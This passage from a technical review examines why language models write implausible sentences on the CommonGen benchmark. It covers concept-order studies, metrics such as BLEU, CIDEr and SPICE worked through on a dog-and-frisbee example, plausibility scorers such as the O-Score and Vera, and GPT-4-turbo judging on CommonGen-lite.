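The two-step system nearly eliminated repeated concepts. Ordinary BART used at least one concept more than once in 34.2% of its test sentences, as it did with the dog in "A dog throws a frisbee and a dog catches it." The two-step system did so in 3.2%. Zhao and colleagues traced the repetition to attention, which is how a model weighs parts of its input as it writes. When the concepts are shuffled, attention jumps around the list and returns to words already used in the sentence.

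The improvement in plausibility was smaller. The team's strongest system tried all the possible orders, 120 for a set of five, and kept the most probable sentence. Crowd workers compared it with three other systems on 100 five-concept sets. Each system's score was the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost, so a score nearer zero is better:

| System compared with the strongest one | Score for common sense |
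|---|---|
| Ordinary BART | −0.38 |
| Two-step system | −0.29 |
| Ordinary BART, trying every order | −0.10 |

Predicting one good order helped a little, and trying every order helped much more. But trying every order also produces up to 120 sentences, and choosing among them may account for part of the gain. The system chose by probability alone, and people found its choices more sensible, so probability must carry a fair amount of information about plausibility. This tempers the findings of the sentence-pair studies.

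Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of order more directly in their 2023 study. They took one BART-large model, trained on concepts in the order of the human sentences, and changed only the order of the test concepts:

| Order of the concepts in the input | SPICE |
|---|---|
| Random | 27.7 |
| Estimated from ConceptNet | 29.1 |
| Taken from a BART-large draft | 33.0 |
| Taken from a human test sentence | 33.5 |

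The ConceptNet order came from random walks along the graph's links. For each pair of concepts a and b, the researchers calculated the fraction of walks containing both in which a came before b. They scored a whole ordering by multiplying the fractions for each pair of neighboring concepts in it. This method worked only slightly better than chance, probably because the links in a graph of facts don't follow the order of an English sentence.

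The range from 27.7 to 33.5 overstates how much order matters in practice. This model had learned to rely on a helpful order, so a random one lowered its score sharply. A BART-large trained on random orders scored 32.3, less than a point below the result with the draft's order. Better fine-tuning could therefore explain about two thirds of the improvement that Zhao and colleagues reported, because they compared their two-step BART, at 33.1, with an older BART score of 30.6. Also, SPICE measures similarity to human sentences, so borrowing the order of a human sentence makes a high score easier to achieve.

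In one published example, OpenAI's Curie model was given {throw, daughter, stream, rock, daddy} and wrote about a "mother throwing her daughter in the stream near the rocks with daddy". It had been fine-tuned on concepts in CommonGen's original order. After fine-tuning on concepts in the order they appear in the human sentences, it wrote about daddy and daughter throwing rocks instead. The smaller Babbage model benefited less reliably from this change, and still wrote about "A dog catching a frisbee and throwing it."

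*Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) introduces Ordered CommonGen, a benchmark that tests whether models can write a sentence using given concepts in a requested order. It lists each of 192 four-concept sets in all 24 possible orders and puts every list into six differently worded prompts, for a total of 27,648 prompts. Of the 36 models tested, the newest from late 2024, Llama 3.1 405B did best, using all four concepts in the requested order in 74.4% of its sentences. GPT-4o did so in 53.3%. With one ideal example in the prompt, the Llama model reached 87.8%, though many smaller models did worse with the example than without it.

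These figures measure whether models follow the input order, and a sentence that doesn't follow it can still make sense. Gemma 2 2B received {dock, dog, jump, water} in all 24 orders and wrote "The dog jumped off the dock into the water" each time. On ordinary CommonGen, that would count as 24 successes. Gemma ignored the input order and described a plausible scene, while the input order seems to have led text-davinci-003 to describe an implausible one.

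Sakai and colleagues measured quality by GPT2-XL's perplexity, which is low when the model assigns high probability to each next word. They didn't have people judge plausibility. GPT2-XL was also one of the five models Kauf and colleagues tested, and it scored the likelier event higher in only 74% of the nanny-type pairs, so it is a poor choice for detecting role reversals.

The perplexity figures offer some indirect support for the idea that constraints lead to odd sentences. Asking for a specific order raised perplexity for all 36 models, from 43.8 to 61.5 for Llama 3.1 405B. Averaged over the models, 91% of sentences used all four concepts when these were nouns, but only 37% did when they were verbs. With four verbs, a model has to invent every participant and fit all the actions into one scene. But Sakai and colleagues report that each combination was manageable for at least one of the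 36 models, which is a further reason to doubt that unfamiliar combinations are an absolute barrier.

### Knowledge that models don't use

A model can have information about plausibility that doesn't show in its sentences. Some evidence comes from a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues of negative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what is not the case. This is the study behind CSK-PN, the collection of true and false relations from which Tian and colleagues took the Statue of Liberty example. It compared models' yes/no answers with sentences they wrote from keywords, and Tian and colleagues cite it for a discrepancy between the two.

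If a model correctly answers that statues aren't alive but then generates a sentence in which one comes to life, missing knowledge alone can't explain the error. However, the two tasks differ in other ways. A yes/no question states the relation to be judged, and a guess is right half of the time. A list such as {statue, liberty, alive} prompts a sentence that joins the words, and a writer has to add a word such as "not" or "looked" to deny the connection.

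*Shades of Zero* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of event: chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with "yesterday" inconceivable. It reports that people tell the four kinds apart intuitively, even though they rate impossible and inconceivable events as about equally unlikely, close to zero. A single number for likelihood therefore can't capture everything people know about whether an event makes sense.

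Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for these distinctions in the values that a model computes as it reads. They took pairs of sentences of different kinds, such as a probable and an impossible one, and recorded the values at the final full stop. For each pair they subtracted one set of values from the other, and then they averaged the differences:

v = average of (h₊ − h₋)

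Here h₊ and h₋ are the lists of values for the two sentences, and v is a direction from one kind of sentence to the other. To classify a new pair, the researchers checked which sentence lay further along v.

In models with at least two billion parameters, this method worked as well as comparing sentence probabilities for every combination of kinds, and sometimes far better. The result held even for pairs designed to mislead, in which the senseless sentence fits the topic and the improbable one doesn't. These pairs came from the set of English sentences that Michaelov and colleagues used, on which probability did so badly. Some apparent ignorance therefore arises because sentence probabilities poorly reflect information that the model has. Kauf and colleagues had found something similar in older models, although a classifier they trained on laptop-type pairs did worse on nanny-type pairs.

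It is less clear that a model could use this information when it writes. The researchers found the direction using labelled examples, which a model doesn't have when it generates a sentence. They give only preliminary evidence that pushing a model's values along v changes its output. Lepori and colleagues also measured how well models recognise a finished sentence, and writing one may be harder because the model must choose each word before the rest of the sentence exists. When it writes "throws" after "A dog", for example, the sentence could still become "A dog throws up", which would be fine.

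### Which causes the experiments isolate

Order is the only one of the five causes that researchers in these studies varied on its own during generation. Zhang and colleagues kept the model and the concepts fixed and got different scores for different orders, but those scores measure similarity to human sentences. The evidence that order affects plausibility is thinner and consists mainly of the 100 sets that Zhao and colleagues gave to crowd workers.

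The studies of sentence pairs instead isolate what raises or lowers the probability of a sentence that a researcher has written. They provide good evidence that topic and word choice can outweigh plausibility. It is reasonable to infer that this is why BART wrote about a dog throwing a frisbee, but the studies don't show it directly. Reporting bias is a more tentative explanation. Kauf and colleagues offer it as one possible explanation for their results, and testing it would require training models on texts that differ in how often they state the obvious.

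The effects of forced words and new combinations on plausibility are still conjecture. A researcher could easily test the effect of forced words by asking one model for sentences with three of the four concepts and then with all four, and having people rate both without knowing which is which. The evidence for unused knowledge is partial. Larger models demonstrably contain the information, but none of these studies has shown a model writing a sentence that its own internal values mark as impossible.

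## Comparing the output with human sentences

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers usually score CommonGen outputs with programs. The simplest programs check whether a sentence contains the given words. Others compare the sentence with the references that people wrote for the same concept set. None of these programs uses knowledge about the things described, such as dogs or frisbees, so they can detect a commonsense failure only if it makes the sentence less similar to the references. Often the failure barely changes that similarity.

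One example shows this for each score in turn. The concepts are {dog, frisbee, catch, throw} and, for simplicity, there is only one reference:

- Reference: "the dog catches the frisbee the man throws"
- Reversed sentence: "the man catches the frisbee the dog throws"
- Sensible sentence: "a boy throws frisbees and a dog catches them"

### Coverage and part of speech

A program checks coverage by reducing every word to its base form ("catches" becomes "catch", "frisbees" becomes "frisbee") and then looking for the concepts. The reversed sentence and the sensible one both contain all four concepts, so both score 100%.

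Two methods turn this into a score for a whole test set. Lin and colleagues averaged the percentage of concepts found in each sentence. CommonGen-lite, a later version of the benchmark with 400 examples, counts only sentences that contain every concept, according to USC INK Lab's *CommonGen Leaderboard*. A model that always leaves out one concept in four gets 75% by the first method and 0% by the second. With T5-large's average of 95.29%, anywhere from about 76% to 95% of its sentences could be complete, so its score can't be compared with the 97.44% that OpenAI's GPT-4 got on CommonGen-lite.

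Reducing words to base forms is also harder than it sounds. *CommonGen-Lite*, a page by the Allen Institute for AI, shows how its program marked some model outputs. For {hat, knit, pile, rock, sit}, one model wrote "The knitted hat sat on a pile of rocks." The program marked this as incomplete, presumably because it tagged "knitted" as an adjective and did not reduce it to "knit". A program that accepts any form of "knit" would have passed the sentence, so coverage figures from different programs may differ even when the outputs are the same.

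The next check is whether the sentence uses each concept as the part of speech that the task specifies, noun or verb. "Pile" is a noun in this set, so a sentence about a man "piling up" hats covers the concept but fails this check. GPT-4 passed in 91.78% of its sentences, and people passed in 98.11%. In the examples from Ai2, every sentence that failed on coverage also failed on part of speech, so the part-of-speech scores seem to count coverage failures too.

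A nonsensical sentence can pass both checks. One model generated "The climber suspends themselves on the rope as they climb the gym's ceiling", and the program flagged no errors in it. The reversed frisbee sentence also passes because "dog" is a noun and "throws" is a verb.

### BLEU

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, proposed a score for machine translation that counts how many runs of words an output shares with the references. For runs of n words, the precision is

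pₙ = runs that also occur in a reference ÷ all runs of n words in the output

A run of words counts as a match at most as many times as it appears in the reference that contains it most often. For the output "the the the the the the the" and the single reference "The cat is on the mat," this limit lowers the single-word precision from 7/7 to 2/7.

| Length of run | Runs in the reversed sentence | Runs shared with the reference |
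|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 8 |
| 2 words | 7 | 5 |
| 3 words | 6 | 2 |
| 4 words | 5 | 1 |

BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a penalty b for short outputs:

BLEU-4 = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

If c is the length of the output and r the length of the reference closest to it in length, b is 1 when c is at least r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. Both sentences have eight words here, so b is 1 and BLEU-4 is (8/8 × 5/7 × 2/6 × 1/5)^(1/4), or about 0.47. The only pairs of adjacent words that don't match are "man catches" and "dog throws".

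The sensible sentence shares three of its nine words with the reference ("frisbees" doesn't match "frisbee", because BLEU compares exact forms) and one pair of adjacent words, "dog catches". It shares no run of three words, which makes the whole product zero. BLEU-4 gives the nonsense sentence 0.47 and the sensible one 0.

Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets, not single sentences. A program adds up the matches and the runs over all sentences before dividing, and the researchers expected accidents of wording to even out. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, likewise say that BLEU works poorly on single sentences because long runs rarely match. A larger test set may even out accidents like the one in the example of the boy and his frisbees, but role reversals will still lower the score only slightly because each changes only a few runs.

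### CIDEr

Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, wanted to measure how closely an image caption resembles what most people would write. They distinguished this from what people like, because readers often didn't choose the most typical caption as the best one. Their score gives more weight to distinctive phrases than to common ones. For a run of words w in a sentence s, the weight is

g(w, s) = (count of w in s ÷ number of runs of that length in s) × log(N ÷ N_w)

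For CommonGen, N is the number of concept sets in the test data and N_w is the number whose references contain w. "The" occurs in the references for most sets, so its weight is close to zero.

The program then compares the output c with a reference s by calculating the cosine between their weights, separately for runs of one, two, three and four words:

cosine = Σ g(w, c) × g(w, s) ÷ (√Σ g(w, c)² × √Σ g(w, s)²)

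The cosine is 1 when the two sentences have the same runs of words in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. CIDEr is the average of this cosine over all references and all four run lengths. The original version first reduces words to their stems.

The exact score for the example depends on how rare each phrase is in the whole collection. If every phrase were equally rare, the reversed sentence would have cosines of 1, 5/7, 2/6 and 1/5, which average 0.56, while the sensible sentence would score only 0.11. The real weights would raise the sensible sentence's score, because "the" and "a" would count for little and the shared words "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw" for more. They might also lower the reversed sentence's score, since "dog throws" is probably rare and doesn't match the reference. But any rare phrase without a match lowers the score, even if it makes sense.

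CIDEr scores can also be confusing because they are reported on different scales. The original CIDEr can't exceed 1. CIDEr-D, a common variant that Chen and colleagues describe, penalizes differences in length and multiplies the result by 10. Lin and colleagues report 15.13 for T5-large and 37.64 for people, so they must have used a larger scale than either. Their CIDEr figures are useful only for comparison with other CommonGen results.

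### SPICE

Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, objected that scores based on shared runs of words measure the wrong kind of similarity. In their example, one caption describes a girl on a tennis court and the other a giraffe in a field, but the two get a high similarity score because both contain "standing on top of a".

To calculate SPICE, a program analyses the grammar of each sentence and lists the objects, their attributes and the relations between them. It merges the lists from all the references into one. If the output has C items, the references have R, and M items match, then

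precision P = M ÷ C, recall Q = M ÷ R, and SPICE = 2PQ ÷ (P + Q)

An ideal program would produce these lists for the frisbee sentences:

| Sentence | Objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | dog, frisbee, man | (dog, catch, frisbee), (man, throw, frisbee) |
| Reversed | dog, frisbee, man | (man, catch, frisbee), (dog, throw, frisbee) |
| Sensible | dog, frisbee, boy | (dog, catch, frisbee), (boy, throw, frisbee) |

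All three objects in the reversed sentence match and neither relation does, since SPICE gives no credit for a relation that is only partly right. Three of five items match in each direction, so precision, recall and SPICE are all 0.6. The sensible sentence also has three matches: the dog, the frisbee and the dog's catch. "Boy" doesn't match "man" because SPICE accepts only synonyms. So the sensible sentence scores 0.6 as well. (A real program might do worse than this, for example by misreading "the frisbee the man throws", which has no "that".)

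| Score | Reversed sentence | Sensible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 100% |
| BLEU-4 | 0.47 | 0 |
| CIDEr, if all phrases were equally rare | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| SPICE, with ideal analysis | 0.6 | 0.6 |

SPICE is the fairest of the three reference-based scores, but it still doesn't distinguish the two sentences. One reason is that CommonGen supplies most of the objects as input. A captioning model has to recognise a dog in a picture before it can mention one, so it deserves credit for the word, whereas a CommonGen model is given "dog". Lin and colleagues saw the shared concepts as a reason to prefer captioning scores, which they thought would then focus on how the concepts are connected. The relations in SPICE do measure those connections, but the objects count just as much.

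Scoring only the relations would help in this example, because the reversed sentence would score 0 and the sensible one 0.5. SPICE makes this fairly easy, since Anderson and colleagues designed it to let researchers score particular kinds of content, such as colors, separately.

SPICE also doesn't measure fluency. Anderson and colleagues warned that a system could exploit this by listing the right content in bad grammar. Researchers still use the score, and *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) repeats the warning for descriptions of traffic scenes.

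### Results for the first models

In 2020, Lin and colleagues published the following scores for models from 2019 or 2020 that they had trained on CommonGen. The last column comes from the students' comparison of 100 concept sets. Its figures add up to more than 100%, presumably because of ties.

| Writer | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | SPICE | Coverage | Ranked first by students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 31.96 | 15.13 | 28.86 | 95.29% | 26.8% |
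| BART | 29.01 | 13.98 | 28.00 | 97.35% | 26.3% |
| UniLM | 30.73 | 14.89 | 27.43 | 89.19% | 21.0% |
| BERT-Gen | 23.47 | 12.61 | 24.82 | 86.06% | 22.3% |
| GPT-2 | 23.73 | 12.19 | 23.57 | 79.09% | 21.5% |
| Levenshtein Transformer with forced words | 11.26 | 10.80 | 20.05 | 94.51% | 3.2% |
| People | 46.49 | 37.64 | 52.43 | 99.33% | – |

With BLEU and SPICE multiplied by 100, the reversed frisbee sentence scores 46.7 on BLEU-4 and 60 on SPICE, both above the human averages. It scores this high only because the example has a single reference with almost the same wording, but it shows that a nonsensical sentence can get a high score.

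The team calculated the human figures by treating each reference as model output and comparing it with the other references for the same set. The 52.43 therefore measures how similar people's sentences are to each other. It is far below 100 because people imagine different scenes and word them differently, not because they often write nonsense.

Lin and colleagues say in the paper that a system better than the average crowd worker should exceed the human score, although the leaderboard lists that score as an upper bound. A system could also exceed it by always choosing the most typical scene. Its sentences would be closer to the average reference than most people's, without being more sensible.

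It is also doubtful whether the four or five references per set cover enough of the sensible scenes. Lin and colleagues compared the references for each set by meaning, found that the typical similarity between them stopped changing at about five, and concluded that five were adequate. But stable similarity only means that a sixth writer would probably differ from the others about as much as they differ from each other. Vedantam and colleagues found five captions per image too few to establish what most people would write, and collected 50. Their writers all looked at the same picture, whereas CommonGen's writers each had to invent a scene, so CommonGen probably needs more references than image captioning does.

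### How well the scores agree with people

Lin and colleagues preferred SPICE because it agreed best with the students' ranking of the six models in the table. They multiplied each model's share of first places by its coverage, ranked the models by the result, and compared this ranking with SPICE's. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.94 for SPICE, 0.91 for CIDEr and 0.78 for BLEU-4.

For six models without ties, the formula is

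ρ = 1 − Σd² ÷ 35

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two neighboring models swap places, each has a d of 1, so ρ is 1 − 2/35, or 0.94. Two such swaps give 0.89. The published figures for the six models in fact yield 0.89, because BART ends up just ahead of T5 (25.60 to 25.54) and BERT-Gen ahead of UniLM. Rounding could explain the difference, since BART and T5 are practically tied. But a tie that close shouldn't decide how good a score looks.

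The agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, since only 12 of the 720 possible orderings of six models would give a correlation of 0.89 or more. However, multiplying by coverage helps SPICE, because SPICE also tends to rise when a sentence contains more of the concepts. With the students' first places alone, the correlation falls to 0.83. Six models are also too few to establish that SPICE is better than CIDEr.

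Image captioning provides better evidence for SPICE. Anderson and colleagues compared average scores with human judgements for 15 competition entries and a set of human captions. The correlation was 0.88 for SPICE, 0.43 for CIDEr and 0.05 for BLEU-4. But these are averages over many captions, and SPICE is much less convincing on individual ones. *Re-evaluating Automatic Metrics for Image Captioning* (2016) tested whether each metric scored a correct caption higher than a slightly altered, wrong one, and SPICE did worst of all the metrics tested. Many commonsense failures also come from one or two words in the wrong place.

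Tian and colleagues compared two other scores with crowd workers' common-sense ratings of individual CommonGen sentences. METEOR, which matches words along with their stems and synonyms, had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the ratings. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning, reached 0.28 with one reference and 0.30 with all of them. The raters' agreement with each other was 0.67. Role reversals help explain BERTScore's weakness, because they keep the same words and change only who does what. Lin and colleagues had rejected BERTScore for much the same reason.

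The BOOST study did not include SPICE or CIDEr in this test, so their agreement with people on single CommonGen sentences remains unknown. BLEU-4 had a correlation of 0.91 with coverage but −0.08 with the commonsense ratings. The second figure may be too low, because Tian and colleagues collected the ratings in five batches that aren't comparable with each other, and pooling them could hide a relationship. In four of the batches, systems with higher BLEU-4 scores tended to get higher ratings, though each of these batches had only four systems. The correlation with coverage is more informative. Much of what BLEU-4 measures on this task is whether a model used the words it was given, and a coverage check measures that more directly.

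SPICE is therefore reasonable for roughly ranking models that differ a lot. The evidence doesn't support using it to judge whether a particular sentence makes sense, or to choose between models as close as T5-large and BART.

### Different references and a misleading press article

CommonGen has two versions of its test references, and the same output gets different scores with each. Version 1.0 has four references per concept set, and version 1.1 adds a fifth.

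| Score | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE, T5-large | 31.60 | 28.86 |
| SPICE, people | 63.50 | 52.43 |
| BLEU-4, T5-large | 28.60 | 31.96 |
| BLEU-4, people | 44.90 | 46.49 |

Adding references moves the two scores in opposite directions. BLEU counts a run of words if it occurs in any reference, so an extra reference creates more chances to match. SPICE merges all the references into one list, so an extra reference makes the list longer and a single short sentence contains a smaller share of it.

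Mixing the versions can reverse a comparison. With version 1.1, RE-T5, a later system that adds retrieved sentences, scored 31.08 on SPICE, and KG-BART, the model with added ConceptNet relations, scored 29.63. KG-BART scored 32.70 with version 1.0, so comparing that score with RE-T5's 31.08 would wrongly rank KG-BART higher. The original study is also easy to misquote, because the published abstract by Lin and colleagues gives 31.6 and 63.5, while the paper's main results use version 1.1.

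An early leaderboard by Lin and colleagues also gives GPT-2 a SPICE score of 25.90 with version 1.0. If GPT-2's score of 26.8 with dynamic beam allocation also comes from version 1.0, that method improved the score only slightly.

The newer leaderboard also lists BLEU-4 scores of 31.83 for BART and 30.62 for UniLM, but the paper gives these as their METEOR scores. BART's BLEU-4 score is 29.01, nearly three points below T5-large's, so the leaderboard makes BART look almost equal to T5-large.

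*New Test Reveals AI Still Lacks Common Sense* (Dawson, 2020), the University of Southern California's own press article, introduced a more serious misunderstanding by reporting that the best model had "an accuracy rate of 31.6% versus 63.5% for humans". These figures are SPICE scores from version 1.0. If they were accuracy rates, people would fail more than a third of the time to write a sensible sentence about something as ordinary as a dog and a frisbee. More than two thirds of T5-large's sentences would also be wrong, but SPICE doesn't measure how many of them made sense.

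## Scoring plausibility without reference sentences

Two kinds of score use a language model's knowledge of everyday life, unlike BLEU, CIDEr and SPICE. Plausibility scorers such as the O-Score calculate a number with a model trained on everyday facts. LLM judges are general-purpose language models that rate a sentence or choose the better of two. In principle, both can recognise a sensible scene that none of the human writers thought of.

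### The O-Score, step by step

Tian and colleagues developed the O-Score for their BOOST system, which uses it to guide a model's choice of words. The calculation starts by turning a sentence into triples like those in ConceptNet, limited to four relations: CapableOf, UsedFor, AtLocation and PartOf. The triples have to record what the sentence says, even if it is absurd, so a sentence about a horse riding a bike should produce (horse, CapableOf, ride a bike).

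The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 nine handwritten examples and had it extract triples from 6,000 sentences, for $12.40. BOOST needed triples for about a million sentences, so they trained a cheaper T5 model to imitate GPT-3.5. Half of the 6,000 sentences came from CommonGen's training data and half from a basic GPT-2, whose sentences made less sense. This mixture helped because training only on sensible sentences would give the extractor few examples of absurd claims.

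The next step uses COMET, a language model trained on collections of everyday facts. Given the start and the relation of a triple, such as "horse" and CapableOf, COMET generates 128 likely endings. A second model converts each ending into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for the ending in the sentence. The score of a triple (h, r, t) is the highest cosine similarity between its own ending t and any of COMET's endings t₁ to t₁₂₈:

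score(h, r, t) = max cos(e(t), e(tⱼ)), for j = 1, …, 128

Here e(t) is the embedding of t. One close match is enough for a high score, which makes sense because a horse can do many different things. A sentence's O-Score is the average or the minimum of its triples' scores.

Take the sentence "A horse rides a bike in the park", with invented scores:

| Triple | Score |
|---|---|
| (horse, CapableOf, ride a bike) | 0.2 |
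| (bike, AtLocation, park) | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.55 |
| Minimum | 0.2 |

Averaging the scores hides the problem with the horse on the bike. The sentence's average of 0.55 would look quite normal, since Alpaca's sentences for CommonGen had an average O-Score of 0.552 when the model received a few examples. If the sentence also mentioned two ordinary things that scored 0.9 each, its average would rise to 0.725 even though the error remained. The minimum would stay at 0.2, and the triple with that score would show what is wrong. However, a single mistake by the extractor or COMET can give a good sentence a low minimum.

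### How well the O-Score agrees with people

Tian and colleagues compared both versions with crowd workers' ratings of common sense, using Spearman's rank correlation:

| Source of the triples | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Triples corrected by hand | 0.37 | 0.35 |

With automatic extraction, the O-Score does about as well as BERTScore with all the references (0.30). This makes it useful when there are no references, but 0.30 is far below the raters' agreement with each other (0.67). The average does slightly better than the minimum, which Tian and colleagues take to mean that sensible parts of a sentence make up for a nonsensical one. The differences are at most 0.02, so they are a weak reason to choose one version over another, and the minimum is probably better for finding individual failures.

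Correcting the triples by hand raises the correlation by only about 0.07, so better extraction can't close most of the gap. One remaining problem is that four relations leave out a lot, including causes and the order of events. "A man is riding camel as he walks through the desert", a sentence from the SAPPHIRE study, would probably pass, because men can ride camels and can walk.

The other problem is the similarity measure, which Tian and colleagues admit sometimes conflicts with human judgment. It may be particularly unreliable for role reversals. For example, it would compare the claim that a dog can throw a frisbee with COMET's 128 endings for what dogs can do, which may well include catching one. "Throw a frisbee" and "catch a frisbee" concern the same game and differ by one word, so their embeddings are probably similar. The researchers don't report a separate test on role reversals.

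Their test of the extractors is similarly lenient, accepting a triple if more than half of its words match the correct one. For example, (dog, CapableOf, throw frisbee) could count as correct for a sentence in which a boy throws the frisbee. T5 got an F1 score of 73.2 out of 100, which combines the share of extracted triples that are correct with the share of correct triples that the extractor finds. The score might be lower if triples also had to name the right participant.

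The O-Score works better for ranking systems than for rating individual sentences. In four of the five batches of CommonGen ratings, it put the systems in the same order as the crowd workers' average ratings for common sense. In the fifth, only the bottom two changed places. Each batch contained only four or six systems, and two of them had been trained to get a high O-Score. Still, people also found that those two made more sense, so the training had not merely exploited quirks of the score.

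### Other plausibility scorers

The comparison with COMET's endings comes from *ACCENT* (Ghazarian, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a score for chatbots. ACCENT extracts pairs of events from a reply and the message before it. It covers 12 relations, including what a person needs before doing something, what happens as a result, and how other people react. It can therefore penalise a chatbot for answering "That is interesting!" when a user describes a car accident. The O-Score has no relation for such breaches of social convention.

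ACCENT's scores had a correlation with human ratings of 0.30 on 100 replies from one collection and 0.22 on 100 from another. It gives a reply 0.5 if it finds no events to compare, so a score near 0.5 can mean that the reply is moderately plausible or that ACCENT had no information about it. Ghazarian and colleagues tested it only on dialogue, but its relations for needs and effects would fill a gap in the O-Score.

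Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Vera*, took a different approach and trained a model to rate a whole statement directly. Its training data consisted of about seven million statements, most of them from two collections of everyday facts and the rest from 19 sets of questions and answers. To create false statements, the researchers attached wrong answers to questions and replaced the subjects of true statements with random ones. Vera calculates a number z for each statement and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

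s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z/T))

A Vera score above 0.5 means the statement is probably correct. Early versions were overconfident, so the researchers chose a value of T that brought the scores closer to the actual frequency of correct statements. In an invented example, a z of 4 gives a score of 0.98 if T is 1 and 0.88 if T is 2. Changing T doesn't change the ranking of statements. Calibration makes a fixed cutoff more meaningful for Vera than for the O-Score, whose cosines aren't probabilities.

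In a preliminary test on ChatGPT's real mistakes, Vera found 74% of the errors (recall), and 91% of what it flagged was an error (precision). It also had higher average accuracy than GPT-4 on commonsense benchmarks, including ones it had not trained on, although the researchers warn that their method may have underestimated GPT-4.

However, CommonGen sentences don't fit Vera's intended input, which is a self-contained statement that is objectively true or false, such as "dogs can throw frisbees". "A dog throws a frisbee" describes a single imagined event, so no fact makes it true or false. A user could first turn each sentence into general claims, but that would reintroduce the extraction errors of the O-Score.

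*Counterfactual Samples Constructing and Training for Commonsense Statements Estimation* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method meant to make scorers more sensitive to the few words that decide whether a statement makes sense. It improved on the best earlier methods by 3.07% across nine datasets. A scorer needs this sensitivity to single words to catch role reversals, but the gain is modest.

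The newest of these methods needs no special training. *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people leave out what everyone knows. Adding "black" to "There is a penguin" barely changes the meaning, while adding "green" changes it a lot. The paper's method, ComPaSS, calculates the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the sentence with and without the detail. Higher similarity means the detail is more plausible.

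They compared ComPaSS with other methods on two ranking tasks. One was to order the possible colors of everyday objects, and the other was to order answers to 55 everyday questions, such as where one would find farmers with a new harvest. These are the rank correlations with human answers:

| Method | Colors | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| ACCENT | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Vera | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Sentence probability, from the Mistral 7B model | 0.51 | 0.48 |
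| ComPaSS with a version of Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| ComPaSS with EVA-CLIP, a model trained on images and text | 0.63 | 0.41 |

The model that had learned from images did best on colors, which is consistent with reporting bias. People mention black sheep more often than they see them, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overestimated how many sheep are black. On the 55 everyday questions, ComPaSS was only 0.01 ahead of plain sentence probability, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few questions.

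For the frisbee sentence, one could compare "Someone throws a frisbee" with "A dog throws a frisbee" and "A boy throws a frisbee." If the method works there, the boy version would change the meaning less than the dog version. ComPaSS ranks alternatives but has no cutoff for nonsense, so it can't determine whether the dog version is acceptable. Cui and colleagues didn't test it on CommonGen.

A model's internal values might also serve as a score. Lepori and colleagues compared directions they found in these values with human ratings, and report that the directions reflect how plausible people judge events to be. This requires access to the internal values, which rules out most commercial models.

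### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is much easier to use because it needs only written instructions. CommonGen-lite, which according to Ai2 comes with 900 human sentences, uses GPT-4-turbo as its judge. The judge receives the concepts and two sentences labelled A and B, one from a model and one from a person. It chooses the sentence that describes the more natural and common scene, or calls a tie.

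The win+tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the model's sentence wins or ties. The leaderboard multiplies it by the shares of sentences that pass the coverage and part-of-speech checks. For gpt-4-0613, a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, this gives

97.44% × 91.78% × 50.44% = 45.11%

USC INK Lab lists two human scores for comparison. The upper bound, 97.13, is the score if human sentences win or tie every time. The lower bound, 48.57, is the score if they do so half the time, as if competing with other human sentences. GPT-4 scores 3.46 points below the lower bound.

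That gap comes from coverage and especially part of speech, not from the judge. GPT-4's win+tie rate is slightly above the lower bound's 50%. An incomplete sentence seems to lose points on both coverage and part of speech, and perhaps again with the judge, which is supposed to prefer complete sentences.

The product can exaggerate the difference between models. GPT-3.5's overall score is 38.06, seven points below GPT-4's, but the judge rated the two models' sentences about equally good. GPT-3.5's win+tie rate is 49.78%. The percentages on the leaderboard fit a total of 900 comparisons, which would mean 454 wins and ties for GPT-4 and 448 for GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be chance.

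A model can have a win+tie rate of 50% and still be worse than people, because ties count in favor of both writers. If 20% of comparisons were ties, two equally good writers would each win 40% and have a win+tie rate of 60%. With that many ties, GPT-4 would have won about 30% of its comparisons and lost nearly 50%. The leaderboard doesn't list ties separately, so the rate that would match people is unknown, but it must be above 50% if there were any ties.

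### The preference for shorter sentences

The judge's instructions include the rule "A simpler and shorter sentence is preferred if it describes the same scene". Zhang and colleagues kept this rule in their 2026 study because LLM judges tend to favor long answers, while the task asks for a short, simple sentence. However, a perfectly plausible sentence can now lose because of its length.

In one of Ai2's examples, the concepts were {ceiling, climb, gym, rope, suspend} and the human sentence was "The boys climbed the rope suspended from the gym ceiling." The judge preferred this to the sentences from all ten models. One GPT-4 version produced a slightly longer description of much the same scene, "In the gym, a man climbs a rope that is suspended from the ceiling." Another model produced a nonsensical sentence in which the climber climbs the gym's ceiling, and it received the same verdict as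 GPT-4's.

The judge can also prefer a sentence that leaves out a required concept. For {demonstrate, machine, sew, use}, Yi-34b-chat wrote "The tailor demonstrates how to use the sewing machine." The program marked "sew" as missing, but the judge preferred this nine-word sentence to the human one. GPT-3.5's 14-word sentence lost, although it used all four concepts.

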